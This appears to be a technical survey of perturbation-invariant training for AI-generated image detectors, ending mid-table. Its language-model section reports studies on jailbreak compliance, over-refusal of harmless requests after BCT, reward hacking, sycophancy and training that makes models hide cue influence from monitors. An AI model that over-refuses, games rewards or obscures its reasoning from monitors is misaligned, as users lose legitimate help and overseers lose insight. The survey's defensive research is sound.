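# Perturbation-invariant training with leave-one-view consistency and gradient-reversal domain confusion

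## What it means for a classifier to ignore a perturbation

Perturbation-invariant training is a group of methods for training classifiers to give the same output when an input changes in a way that doesn't affect the correct answer. For example, a classifier should give a photograph of a dog the same label before and after a website compresses it. Neural networks often fail at this. One remedy adds a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement between copies of the same input. Another trains a second classifier to identify the change from the network's internal features. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of that classifier's gradient before passing it back to the network, so that the features become useless for identifying the change, an outcome called domain confusion. The term "leave-one-view consistency", for a penalty that compares each copy with the combined prediction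 of the others, has no established definition in the literature. There also appears to be no published evaluation of this penalty combined with gradient reversal.

"Ignoring" a change can mean several things, some much more demanding than others, and the two remedies aim at different ones.

### A detector of AI-generated images

*Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a program that receives an image and outputs the probability that an AI system generated it. The program has two parts. The first is DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network that turns the image into a list of 768 numbers, called the feature vector. The second is a small two-layer network that turns the feature vector into scores for "real" and "fake". The general name for the first part is the feature extractor, written f below, and the second is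 the task head, g.

Images rarely reach such a detector in their original state, because platforms compress and shrink them first. Yang and colleagues' baseline detector classified 86.2% of clean images correctly, but only 56.8% after JPEG compression at quality 70 and 52.3% at quality 30, which is barely better than guessing. Newer detectors handle these changes better. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an average of 92.1% over fourteen degraded settings, though its method does worse than two rivals when the image shrinks to half size or the JPEG quality drops below 80.

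Here x is the clean image and T(x; k, s) is the perturbed one, where k is the type of perturbation (JPEG compression, blur, downsizing) and s is its strength. A view is any one copy of the image, clean or perturbed. For training, Yang and colleagues drew JPEG quality from 30, 50, 70 and 90, the width σ of a Gaussian blur from 1, 2 and 3, and the downsizing factor from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These scales are not comparable, and for JPEG quality and the downsizing factor, a lower number means a stronger perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put fifteen types of corruption on a common scale of five levels. Even there, fog does more damage than brightness at the same level, so they divide each classifier's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet.

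Whoever applies the perturbation knows k and s, so both can be used as training labels without extra annotation. Wei, Qiu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nuisance-Label Supervision* that most people discard them.

### Equal labels, equal probabilities, equal features

Let p(x) stand for the probabilities that the head computes from f(x). A detector could ignore a perturbation in any of these senses:

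- Equal labels: the most probable class is the same for x and for T(x; k, s).
- Equal probabilities: p(x) = p(T(x; k, s)).
- Equal features: f(x) = f(T(x; k, s)).

Equal features imply equal probabilities, because the same head applied to the same vector gives the same output. Equal probabilities imply equal labels. Neither implication holds in reverse. A detector that gives a clean fake a 95% chance of being fake, and its compressed copy 55%, gives both the same label despite the very different probabilities. If the head uses only the first number in the feature vector, then (2, 0) and (2, 5) produce identical probabilities from different features.

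The implications require exact equality, which training only approximates. If the head multiplies a feature by 50, a shift of just 0.1 in that feature moves the score by 5, enough to lower the predicted probability that an image is fake from 92% to 8%.

Changes in labels, features and probabilities are measured differently. For labels, Hendrycks and Dietterich use the flip probability, the share of cases in which the top label changes between versions of an image. For features, a distance between vectors is enough. For probabilities, the usual choice is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), summed over the classes. It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are equal. If p is a 90/10 prediction on the clean view and q is a 60/40 prediction on the compressed one, the divergence is 0.23 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping p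 and q gives 0.31. Because the measure is asymmetric, many training losses use both directions.

Invariance is useful only if the detector is also accurate, because none of these measures depends on the correct labels. A detector that answers "real" to every image never changes its answer when an image is perturbed, and it can have perfectly constant features.

### Matching each image or matching populations

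All of the goals above compare an image with its own perturbed copy. A weaker condition requires only that the feature vectors of the compressed images have the same distribution as those of the clean ones. If every image keeps its features under compression, and the images to compress are chosen at random, the distributions match. But they can also match even if compression changes every image's features.

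Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a single-bit example that also applies to the detector. Suppose the feature is 1 for half of the clean images and 0 for the rest, and compression always flips it. Half of the compressed images then also have a 1, so nobody could tell from the feature alone whether an image had been compressed, even though compression changes the feature in every image. If the feature were 1 for clean fakes and 0 for clean photographs, a head that used it would be right on every clean image and wrong on every compressed one. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for functions with a yes-or-no output, no set of statistical independence conditions bounds how often the outputs for two versions of an input agree.

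That is a worst case. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) had already described the distributional condition as necessary but not sufficient, but they report that enforcing it worked well in their text experiments. The mathematics does not guarantee similar results for images.

Mutual information is the natural measure of the population condition. It is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the perturbation, and it is zero exactly when the distributions match. If half of the images are clean and half are compressed, the uncertainty before the features are known is 0.69 nats. If the features contain a single clue that is right 90% of the time for either kind of image, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. For the flipped bit, it is zero. Wei and colleagues say they aim to minimize the mutual information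 between the nuisance (here, k or s) and f(x). Gradient reversal is also meant to do this, whereas a consistency loss works directly on the pairs.

Perturbation and label are sometimes correlated in the data. *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of generated images that contain text, stores its fakes as PNG files, while some of its real images are JPEGs. On such data, a feature that only separates real from fake also carries information about compression, so driving the mutual information to zero would damage it. Veitch and colleagues show that, depending on how the correlation arises, the right condition may be a match within each label, with fakes compared only to fakes.

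### Augmentation and explicit losses

The standard defence is data augmentation, which means training on perturbed copies with their original labels. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. For a fake image, a probability of 0.9 on "fake" gives a loss of 0.11 nats, 0.6 gives 0.51, and 0.1 gives 2.30.

Only the label and the final probability enter that formula. The loss therefore doesn't penalise a network for putting clean and compressed fakes in distant regions of feature space, as long as the head maps both regions to "fake". Cross-entropy does indirectly encourage equal probabilities, because it pushes both views of a fake towards a probability of 1, and at zero loss the two probabilities would coincide. Botev, Bauer and De (2022) call this implicit invariance in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation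 improves supervised learning*. However, training normally stops well short of zero loss, so a gap like the one between 0.9 and 0.6 can persist.

Two papers report different effects of augmentation on invariance, but they can both be right because they use different baselines. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, trained a nine-layer network on small photographs with heavy augmentation. They then measured the distance between the features of an image and those of its transformed copy, relative to the typical distance between different images. By that measure, the features were no more invariant than the raw pixels. Adding a loss on feature differences made them much more invariant in every layer but the last, and accuracy was 92.2% with the loss and 91.5% without it. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*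 (2018) found that augmentation made nearly all layers of a network more invariant than those of the same network trained without it, which is a much easier standard to meet than being more invariant than raw pixels.

Botev and colleagues found the same ordering in predictions. Augmentation reduced the KL divergence between views, and an explicit KL penalty reduced it further. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose from 79.3% to 80.1% for one of their networks. Their transformations were crops and flips, so the size of the gain may not carry over to compression or blur. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) uses a looser constraint, penalising only the difference between the two views' losses. For a two-class detector, equal losses mean equal probabilities, since the probability of "fake" fixes that of "real". With a thousand classes, the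 probabilities of the 999 wrong ones could still differ between views.

The detector of Yang and colleagues allows a rough comparison between augmentation and an explicit consistency penalty, though they draw a different one. They credit their gains to two consistency losses, one on features and one on predictions. But they kept DINOv2 frozen and trained only the head, and a loss computed from frozen features gives the head no gradient. The version with only the feature loss therefore amounts to plain cross-entropy on clean and degraded copies. It averaged 70.7% over three JPEG settings, against 54.1% for the baseline without paired views. The version with only the prediction loss reached 72.9%. On this reading, augmentation accounts for about 16.6 points and the explicit penalty for about two, unless the training runs differed in some way the paper doesn't report.

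Networks also encode compression in their features when no task requires it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of 47 vision networks. For some networks, the classifiers identified which of six JPEG settings had been used with over 80% accuracy. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that training with a combination of ordinary augmentations (colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale) cut this sensitivity by a large factor.

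### Whether the correct label survives

Augmentation and invariance losses both assume that the perturbation preserves the label, meaning that the correct label for T(x; k, s) is the correct label for x. With photographs of dogs, a person can check this by looking. The detector's label describes where the image came from, so every perturbation preserves it, and a generated image is still generated after blurring. But blur can remove the evidence of the image's origin, so training needs the stronger assumption that enough evidence remains in the perturbed image to determine the label.

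For moderate JPEG compression this seems to hold. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that its detector, CuRe, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on real and fake images) of 92.8% at quality 100, 92.7% at quality 70 and 90.4% at quality 30. Over the same range another detector, GAPL, fell from 91.3% to 74.7%, even though the images still contained enough evidence for CuRe to classify most of them correctly. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) attributes drops in accuracy under blur and JPEG compression to the loss of low-level artifacts. That explanation applies to the traces that the affected detectors depend on, and other traces may remain.

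Blur weakens fine traces much more than coarse ones. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of a repeating pattern by exp(−σ²ω²/2), where ω is 2π divided by the pattern's period in pixels. At σ = 2, a pattern that repeats every four pixels keeps about 0.7% of its contrast. If its original contrast was five grey levels, 0.04 of a level remains, and an eight-bit image file cannot store steps smaller than one level. A pattern that repeats every 64 pixels keeps 89% of its contrast even at σ = 5. *MiraGe* (2025) reports a result consistent with this: its detector averaged 91.9% over a set of degradations that included blur at σ = 3 and σ = 5. So blur has to be very heavy before it defeats every possible detector.

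Invariance to an extreme blur would stop the detector from distinguishing some generated images from photographs. When σ is far larger than the image, every pixel takes on the average colour, so a generated image x and a photograph x′ with the same average become the same flat rectangle. If the detector's probabilities had to stay the same under this blur T, then p(x) = p(T(x)) = p(T(x′)) = p(x′), and it would have to give the same verdict on two clean images it could otherwise tell apart. This is a case of excessive invariance. Milder forms are a real worry for this detector in particular, since Stojnić and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to compression traces were better at spotting generated images.

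### Random corruption and deliberate attack

So far the perturbation has been a side effect of how a platform processes every upload, but an attacker chooses it after studying the detector. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy over corruptions drawn at roughly the frequency with which they occur in the world, and adversarial robustness as the accuracy under the worst small change δ, with the size of δ kept below some budget b. If a detector is right on 990 of 1,000 possible perturbations of an image, its average accuracy on that image is 99%, but its accuracy is zero against an attacker who can find one of the other ten.

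Someone who wants a fake to pass can save it at every JPEG quality and post whichever version the detector misses, without inventing a new kind of noise. This is a worst case over the same k and s that random testing averages over. A defender can check all of a few dozen settings, but nobody can check every possible change to millions of pixels.

Robustness to common perturbations is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks, and vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work showing that networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already beaten still gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

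## Consistency losses between a clean and a perturbed view

A consistency loss measures the difference between a model's features or predicted probabilities for two views of an input, and training reduces it along with the classification error. Papers differ mainly in which layer they compare and in which of the two views they backpropagate through.

### One training step

In Degradation-Consistent Paired Training (DCPT), the method of Yang and colleagues, a step begins with a batch of 64 labelled images. For each image, the training program does the following:

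1. It takes a random crop of 504 by 504 pixels, sometimes mirrored, as the clean view.
2. It copies the clean view and, half of the time, applies JPEG compression, blur or downsizing to the copy.
3. It runs both views through the same feature extractor and the same task head. This gives two feature vectors, f_c (clean) and f_d (degraded), and two sets of probabilities, p_c and p_d.
4. It computes the cross-entropy (CE) of each view against the label y, then a consistency loss on the features and another on the predictions, and adds them up.
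5. It computes the gradient of the total for every trainable weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The total is

L = CE(p_c, y) + CE(p_d, y) + 0.5 · L_feat + 0.1 · L_pred

When the copy stays clean, the two views are identical and the consistency losses are zero. Because some copies stay clean, only about a quarter of the cross-entropy terms come from degraded images. After training, the detector processes each image once, so the method doesn't slow it down.

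Khazem (2026) describes a variant called MaCS in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*. It adds mild noise and blur to the second view and applies cross-entropy only to the clean one, so a perturbed image can influence the network only through the consistency loss. In DCPT, the perturbed image also has its own label, which matters a great deal when interpreting the results.

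### Distances between features and between predictions

For features, Yang and colleagues use the cosine distance:

L_feat = 1 − (f_c · f_d) / (‖f_c‖ ‖f_d‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when the two feature vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. It ignores length, so a distance of zero guarantees neither equal features nor equal probabilities. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 6) have a cosine distance of zero, but a head that adds the two numbers outputs 3 for one and 9 for the other. The squared distance ‖f_c − f_d‖² does depend on length (it is 20 here), but it can shrink without any change in the predictions. If the extractor halves all its features, the squared distance falls to a quarter, and the head can undo the change by doubling its weights.

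For predictions, Khazem uses the KL divergence in one direction, KL(p_c‖p_d). Yang and colleagues add up both directions:

L_pred = KL(p_c‖p_d) + KL(p_d‖p_c)

For the 90/10 and 60/40 predictions compared earlier, that comes to 0.54 nats. Khazem cites Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that no class probability can differ between the views by more than √(KL/2). A one-way divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows a gap of at most ten percentage points. This bound holds only for the perturbed view it was computed on, and Khazem notes that a small average divergence over sampled perturbations doesn't bound the divergence for the worst one.

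AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019, compares three predictions at once. It makes two perturbed copies of each image by blending several chains of ordinary augmentations, and averages the three predictions into m = (p_c + p_1 + p_2)/3. Its consistency loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average distance of the predictions from m:

JS = ⅓ [KL(p_c‖m) + KL(p_1‖m) + KL(p_2‖m)]

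If the three probabilities of "fake" are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, their average m is 0.75 and the loss is 0.04 nats. Each prediction contributes to the average it has to match, unlike when the target comes only from the other views.

The choice between KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence matters in practice when views disagree badly. Two predictions that contradict each other with 99.9% confidence have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, but their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.685 nats, just under the two-view maximum of ln 2, or 0.693 (ln 3 for three views). If a perturbation occasionally destroys the evidence in an image, a few such images can dominate a batch under KL, while the Jensen-Shannon loss limits each image's contribution.

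### Collapse to a constant output

A network that outputs the same features and probabilities for every image has zero loss under every formula above. Consistency alone therefore can't train a classifier, and something else in the training has to penalize constant outputs.

In DCPT and MaCS, the task loss prevents collapse to a constant prediction. If half of the images are fake, the best constant prediction is 50%, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats per view, or 1.39 for the pair. Suppose a detector instead gives a fake image a 90% probability of being fake on the clean view and 60% on the degraded one. Its cross-entropy for the pair is 0.62 nats, and the inconsistency adds another 0.05 at Yang and colleagues' weight of 0.1. Collapse would give about twice that total loss. In this example, collapse would give the lower loss if the weight on the prediction-consistency loss went above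 about 1.4.

Long before that point, a consistency loss can make the detector less confident in its correct predictions. For the same fake, the cross-entropy gradient pushes the clean view's score for "fake" up with a strength of only 0.10, because the prediction is already nearly right. The symmetric KL gradient pushes that score down with a strength of 0.46 times the loss's weight, because lowering the clean prediction is one way to bring the two views together. At any weight above about 0.22, the downward push is stronger, and the training step lowers the detector's confidence.

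The stop-gradient removes this pull. Yang and colleagues treat p_c inside L_pred as a constant, so the loss acts only through the degraded view and pushes up its "fake" score. They say this keeps the detector from satisfying the constraint by making both views equally uncertain. Khazem's training algorithm lists no stop-gradient but has a different safeguard, a margin penalty that applies whenever the correct class's score leads the runner-up by less than 1. A constant output can't avoid this penalty.

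Even with a stop-gradient, a network that gives the same output for every input has zero consistency loss. The stop-gradient also doesn't fully isolate the clean view, because both views share the same weights and an update for the perturbed view changes the clean view's output too. The risk of collapse to a constant output is much greater in self-supervised learning, which has no labels to penalize it. Jing, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *Order-preserving Consistency Regularization for Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, note that directly matching the two feature vectors of a symmetric network makes it collapse, and that methods of this kind therefore pass one of the vectors through an extra non-linear layer before comparing them.

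Using the clean view as a fixed reference can cause errors because the clean prediction may be wrong. If the detector gives a clean fake a 20% probability of being fake and its degraded copy 60%, the consistency loss pulls the better prediction towards the worse one. In DCPT, the cross-entropy loss on the label easily outweighs this pull. It pushes the degraded score up with a strength of 0.40, while the consistency loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.08. Methods without labels have no such correction.

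### Whether the consistency losses explain DCPT's results

Yang and colleagues trained on about 51,500 photographs and as many fakes, and tested on images from nine generators under eight degraded settings. DCPT raised average accuracy over those settings from the baseline's 64.0% to 73.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.2% to 85.3%. Gains were largest under JPEG compression, at 15.7 to 17.9 points depending on the quality. They were 7.6 points under the heaviest blur and 10.3 points under downsizing to a quarter.

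The feature loss can't have contributed to these gains, because Yang and colleagues froze the extractor. The paper's total of 197,000 trainable parameters confirms this, since a head with layers of 768, 256 and 2 units alone has 197,378 weights and biases.

The inference that the "feature only" gain comes from cross-entropy on degraded views holds only if the baseline was trained without that term. The paper says that the baseline had no paired training, but not whether it saw any degraded images. The baseline probably lacked the term, because otherwise it would have been the same procedure as the "feature only" version, and a 16.6-point gap between two runs of the same procedure is implausible.

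It also follows, though Yang and colleagues don't say so, that the version with only the prediction loss and the full method have identical gradients. Yet the prediction-loss version averaged 72.9% under JPEG and 84.8% on clean images, while the full method averaged 71.1% and 85.3%. Since the test images were the same, the gap most likely comes from chance differences between training runs, such as the order of the images and the choice of degradations. Yang and colleagues report a single figure for each version, without repeated runs to show how large such differences are. They attribute the gap to the feature loss stabilising representations under blur and resizing, but the feature loss cannot do this because the representations never change.

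If two runs of the same procedure can differ by 1.8 points, the ablation provides little evidence about the explicit penalty. "Prediction only" beat "feature only" by 2.2 points and the full method beat it by 0.4, but both margins could be noise.

B-Free, a reference model in the same paper, used no consistency loss but scored well above DCPT on both clean images (90.1%) and the degraded settings (82.5%). Its developers, whose training images Yang and colleagues reused, trained all 86.5 million weights with cross-entropy on images that included blurred, compressed and rescaled ones. B-Free also classifies each image from five crops instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate any single cause. Adding the two losses to B-Free's training would test them much better, and Yang and colleagues list applying DCPT to fully fine-tuned models as future work.

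MaCS offers somewhat firmer evidence, because Khazem trained whole networks and repeated each run three times. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, a ResNet-50 network's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.2%, and its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 20.0% to 24.6%. Repeated runs of the same method typically varied by a point or less. But the baseline had neither the consistency loss nor the margin penalty, so the gains reflect their combined effect. MaCS also trains on noise and blur, which resemble corruptions in the test set, whereas AugMix deliberately excludes the test corruptions from its augmentations. For the effect of the consistency loss beyond that of augmentation, the best figure so far is still the 0.8-point gain that Botev and colleagues measured on ImageNet with crops and flips.

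### The objection that equal features are too strict

When the extractor is trainable, the objection to a feature loss is that it changes the extractor too much. A compressed image differs from the original, and Jing and colleagues consider it reasonable for a network to represent the two differently. For example, a detector might rely less on fine detail when one of its features indicates heavy compression. Requiring equal features would prevent this, even if the final predictions agreed.

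Jing and colleagues also object to matching predictions, but for a different reason. Suppose a classifier ranks horse above donkey above mouse for a picture of a horse. A loss that compares only the top class doesn't penalize the ranking horse, mouse, donkey for the perturbed view, although a horse looks far more like a donkey than like a mouse. This is a fair criticism of methods that compare only the most probable class, but it doesn't apply to the KL and Jensen-Shannon losses above, which reach zero only when the probabilities of all classes match.

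Their alternative, order-preserving consistency, targets only the part of the feature change that affects the classification. It treats the perturbed features z_a as a mixture of the original features z_o and a residual z_n:

z_a = λ z_o + (1 − λ) z_n, so z_n = (z_a − λ z_o) / (1 − λ)

The head then classifies the residual as if it were an image, and the loss is lowest when every class is equally probable. For a linear head, class scores mix in the same proportions as features do. If the residual gives every class the same score K, the perturbed view's score for class i is λ times the original score plus (1 − λ)K. Because λ is positive and the added term is the same for every class, the classes keep their order, such as horse above donkey above mouse. The features may still differ in any direction that doesn't affect the head's output.

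Multiplying the scores by λ also makes the prediction less confident, an effect the paper's description understates. In the object-classification experiments, λ rises from 0 to about 0.58. At 0.58, a clean prediction of 90/10 gives a target of 78/22 for the perturbed view. If the two views have identical features, the residual equals the original features, so the head classifies it confidently and the loss penalises that confidence. Jing and colleagues show that equal features are a special case of their condition, but their proof uses the plain difference z_a − z_o. With that difference, every class score shifts by the same amount, so the two views' probabilities are exactly equal.

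In effect, the method matches the prediction for the perturbed image to a softened copy of the clean prediction. That may be a sensible target, since a degraded image usually contains less evidence. Jing and colleagues report clear advantages on five tasks in which the training and test images differ in style or conditions. With only two classes, as in the detector of generated images, preserving the order of the classes means preserving the predicted label.

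### Outputs or activations in language models

Researchers who train language models face the same choice of layer. Here the clean view is a prompt, and the perturbed view is the same prompt with text added or rewritten in a way that shouldn't change the answer. In sycophancy, the added text is the user's mistaken opinion, which the model tends to agree with. In a jailbreak, the new wording gets the model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly.

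Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on outputs. The model first answers the clean prompt, and training then makes that answer, y, more probable after the altered prompt:

L_BCT = −log π(y | altered prompt)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) works on internal features. It comes from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The loss compares h, the vector that each layer of the model passes on to the next at each token (a word or piece of a word):

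L_ACT = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

The average covers all layers and the tokens shared at the end of both prompts. The target h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the model made before training, so the stop-gradient target stays fixed throughout training, not just within a single step. BCT's target is also fixed, because the model generates it in advance. Neither method needs a task loss to prevent collapse, because a constant output would not match most of these fixed targets, which differ between prompts.

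Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the sycophantic prompt. The share of questions on which the model did not follow the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Copying a single layer gave only 65%, so they applied the loss to all layers. Training on every token position was unstable, so the loss covers only the ending that the two prompts share.

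The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 3 27B resisted wrong suggestions 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT. On one jailbreak test set, BCT cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. In one test, the model answered 98.1% of these requests before training, 73.1% after BCT and 95.2% after ACT. Using both losses together gave roughly the same result as BCT alone.

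Irpan and colleagues also tracked each loss while training on the other. During BCT, the activations for the two prompts moved further apart even as the answers converged. ACT barely lowered the BCT loss. Exactly equal features would give equal outputs, but ACT only reduces the differences between features, and it leaves the altered part of the prompt alone, so the model can still attend to that part while composing an answer.

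A later comparison favoured ACT over BCT. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested both methods on five models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Fixed jailbreaks succeeded less often with ACT on three models and with BCT on the other two. As a harder test, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. The table gives the attacker's success rate and each defended model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

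| Model | Attack success, undefended | With ACT | With BCT | MMLU, undefended | With ACT | With BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |

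ACT was at least as robust as BCT on every model, but it also reduced general knowledge more on every model, by up to 7.9 points on GPT-OSS-20B. Shah and colleagues describe both methods as staying within a few points of the undefended models, which understates ACT's losses.

They attribute ACT's advantage to where each loss acts. BCT trains on the whole chain of reasoning, often hundreds or thousands of tokens, and may link a refusal to the reasoning that usually precedes it. ACT trains on about six formatting tokens just before the reasoning starts. To test this explanation, they replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that ended in a decision to comply. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while BCT lost its protection on most of the five.

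That supports the explanation, but other differences between the two studies could have contributed to the reversal. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini with its reasoning switched off and trained on 830 to 1,330 pairs of prompts. Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs, and added a loss on harmless prompts to limit damage to the models' other abilities.

Both methods assume that the clean answer is a good one, and they have no label to correct it if it isn't. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues ensured that it was good by keeping only the requests that the model refused when asked plainly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied both methods to models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell by 55.2 percentage points under ACT and 48.5 under BCT. Sycophancy rose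 by 18.8 points under ACT and 10.0 under BCT, though the BCT result was too inconsistent across runs to rule out chance. Africa and Mani point out that their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to the clean prompts too, so the training reinforced the fault.

The objection about strictness also applies to BCT. Its target is an answer to a prompt without the cue, so the target never mentions the cue, and training towards it penalises the model for mentioning the cue when the altered prompt contains one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on two models, using only questions where the cue had changed the model's answer. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often in those cases, which makes its influence harder for a human or an automated monitor to spot. Training on two identical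 copies of the clean prompt had no such effect, so the consistency loss was responsible. Imran and colleagues expect the same problem with ACT but didn't test it.

Their alternative holds only one behaviour constant, such as choosing the answer that the cue suggests. The model answers each version of a question 128 times. If it follows the cue in a share p of its answers to the altered prompt and picks the same option in a share p₀ of its answers to the clean one, each answer to the altered prompt earns a reward of

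r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if that answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With p at 40% and p₀ at 5%, following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14. The rest of the answer doesn't enter the formula, so the model loses nothing by mentioning the cue.

BCT reduced cue-following more than rate matching did on the kind of cue used in training. On five other kinds, the two methods did equally well with Llama 3.1 8B, but only rate matching lowered average cue-following with GPT-OSS-20B. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, but it sampled 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 answers, compared with 2,048 for BCT. It mostly left the models as willing to mention the cue as before, though GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue significantly less often. The reward never penalised mentioning the cue, but Imran and colleagues warn that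 this spillover can happen when following a cue and mentioning it nearly always go together, because the reward then can't affect one separately from the other.

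## Leave-one-view consistency, which matches each view to the others

Most of the losses above compare two views, often using one as the reference for the other. With three or more views, the target for each view can come from all the others. "Leave-one-view consistency" is a natural name for this, but similar names already refer to other things. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) uses "leave-one-out contrastive learning" to mean training a network with several feature spaces, each sensitive to a single augmentation and invariant to the others. For a model that fuses several inputs, such as images from two cameras, leaving out a view would mean dropping one input. In robustness testing, it could mean excluding one perturbation from training so that it is new at test time.

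The closest published relative seems to be *Multi-Agent Learning with Cooperation-Driven Optimization Dynamics* (2026), which trains several networks together and pulls each towards a consensus of the others' predictions. An older method, *Deep Mutual Learning* (2017), trains each network on the labels and its peers' predicted probabilities. Leave-one-view consistency has the same structure but passes several views of one image through a single network. No published experiment appears to test it under this name, so the worked examples here are calculations, not experimental results.

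### The loss and its gradients

For m views with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_m, the target for view i is the mean of the other m − 1 predictions:

t_i = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ p_j, summed over every view j except i

The loss is the average cross-entropy between each prediction and its target:

L = (1/m) · Σ CE(p_i, t_i), where CE(p, t) = −Σ t ln p, summed over the classes

A stop-gradient treats every t_i as a constant, so the cross-entropy and KL(t_i‖p_i) differ only by a constant and have the same gradient. But the raw cross-entropy is a poor measure of disagreement because it doesn't reach zero when the views agree. For example, if three views all give a fake a 90% chance of being fake, the loss is 0.33 nats.

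Suppose the detector sees three views of a fake image:

| View | Probability of "fake" | Target | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| Lightly compressed | 0.8 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Heavily compressed | 0.3 | 0.85 | −0.55 |

The gradient with respect to a view's "fake" score is the prediction minus the target. (The full loss divides all three gradients by m.) Training moves each score against its gradient, so the two good views' scores go down and the bad view's score goes up. The gradients always sum to zero, because each prediction has weight 1/(m − 1) in m − 1 targets, so the targets add up to the same total as the predictions. The loss would push the scores in the same directions if the image were a photograph and the third view were the only good one.

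The head's last layer adds the same bias to the score of every view, so the gradient for that bias is the sum of the three score gradients. Because this sum is zero, the consistency loss never changes the bias. It can only change weights that affect the views differently.

Cross-entropy on the true label pushes all three scores up, with strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. When the consistency loss's weight is above about 0.29, it pulls the clean view's score down harder than the label pushes it up. For the lightly compressed view, the threshold is 1. Above these thresholds, the detector loses confidence in correct answers, as it can with two views, and here the stop-gradient doesn't prevent it.

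### Whether leaving the view out matters

The obvious alternative is to match every view to the mean of all m predictions, p̄, including its own. This mean is a mixture of the view's own prediction and its leave-one-out target:

p̄ = (1/m) · p_i + ((m − 1)/m) · t_i

Subtracting both sides from p_i gives

p_i − p̄ = ((m − 1)/m) · (p_i − t_i)

Including the view therefore multiplies every gradient by (m − 1)/m. In the example, the gradients shrink by a third, to +0.23, +0.13 and −0.37. Raising the loss weight by half restores them exactly. With ten views, they shrink by only 10%. The identity holds for each class separately, so adding classes doesn't change the result.

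*Multi-Agent Learning with Cooperation-Driven Optimization Dynamics* justifies leaving a network out of its own consensus on the grounds that less confident peers can slow down a network that already predicts the right class. With the fixed mean used here, leaving the view out instead increases the pull on the confident clean view from 0.23 to 0.35.

The choice matters when the target isn't a simple, fixed mean. *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) combines views in two other ways, though to repair attacked images at test time rather than to train a network. One averages the views' raw scores before converting them to probabilities. The other sharpens the mean prediction by raising each probability to the power 1/T, with T below 1, and rescaling. Both include every view. The table applies them to the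 same three predictions, along with a plain mean that has no stop-gradient.

| Target | Gradients with own view included | Gradients with own view left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean | +0.23, +0.13, −0.37 | +0.35, +0.20, −0.55 |
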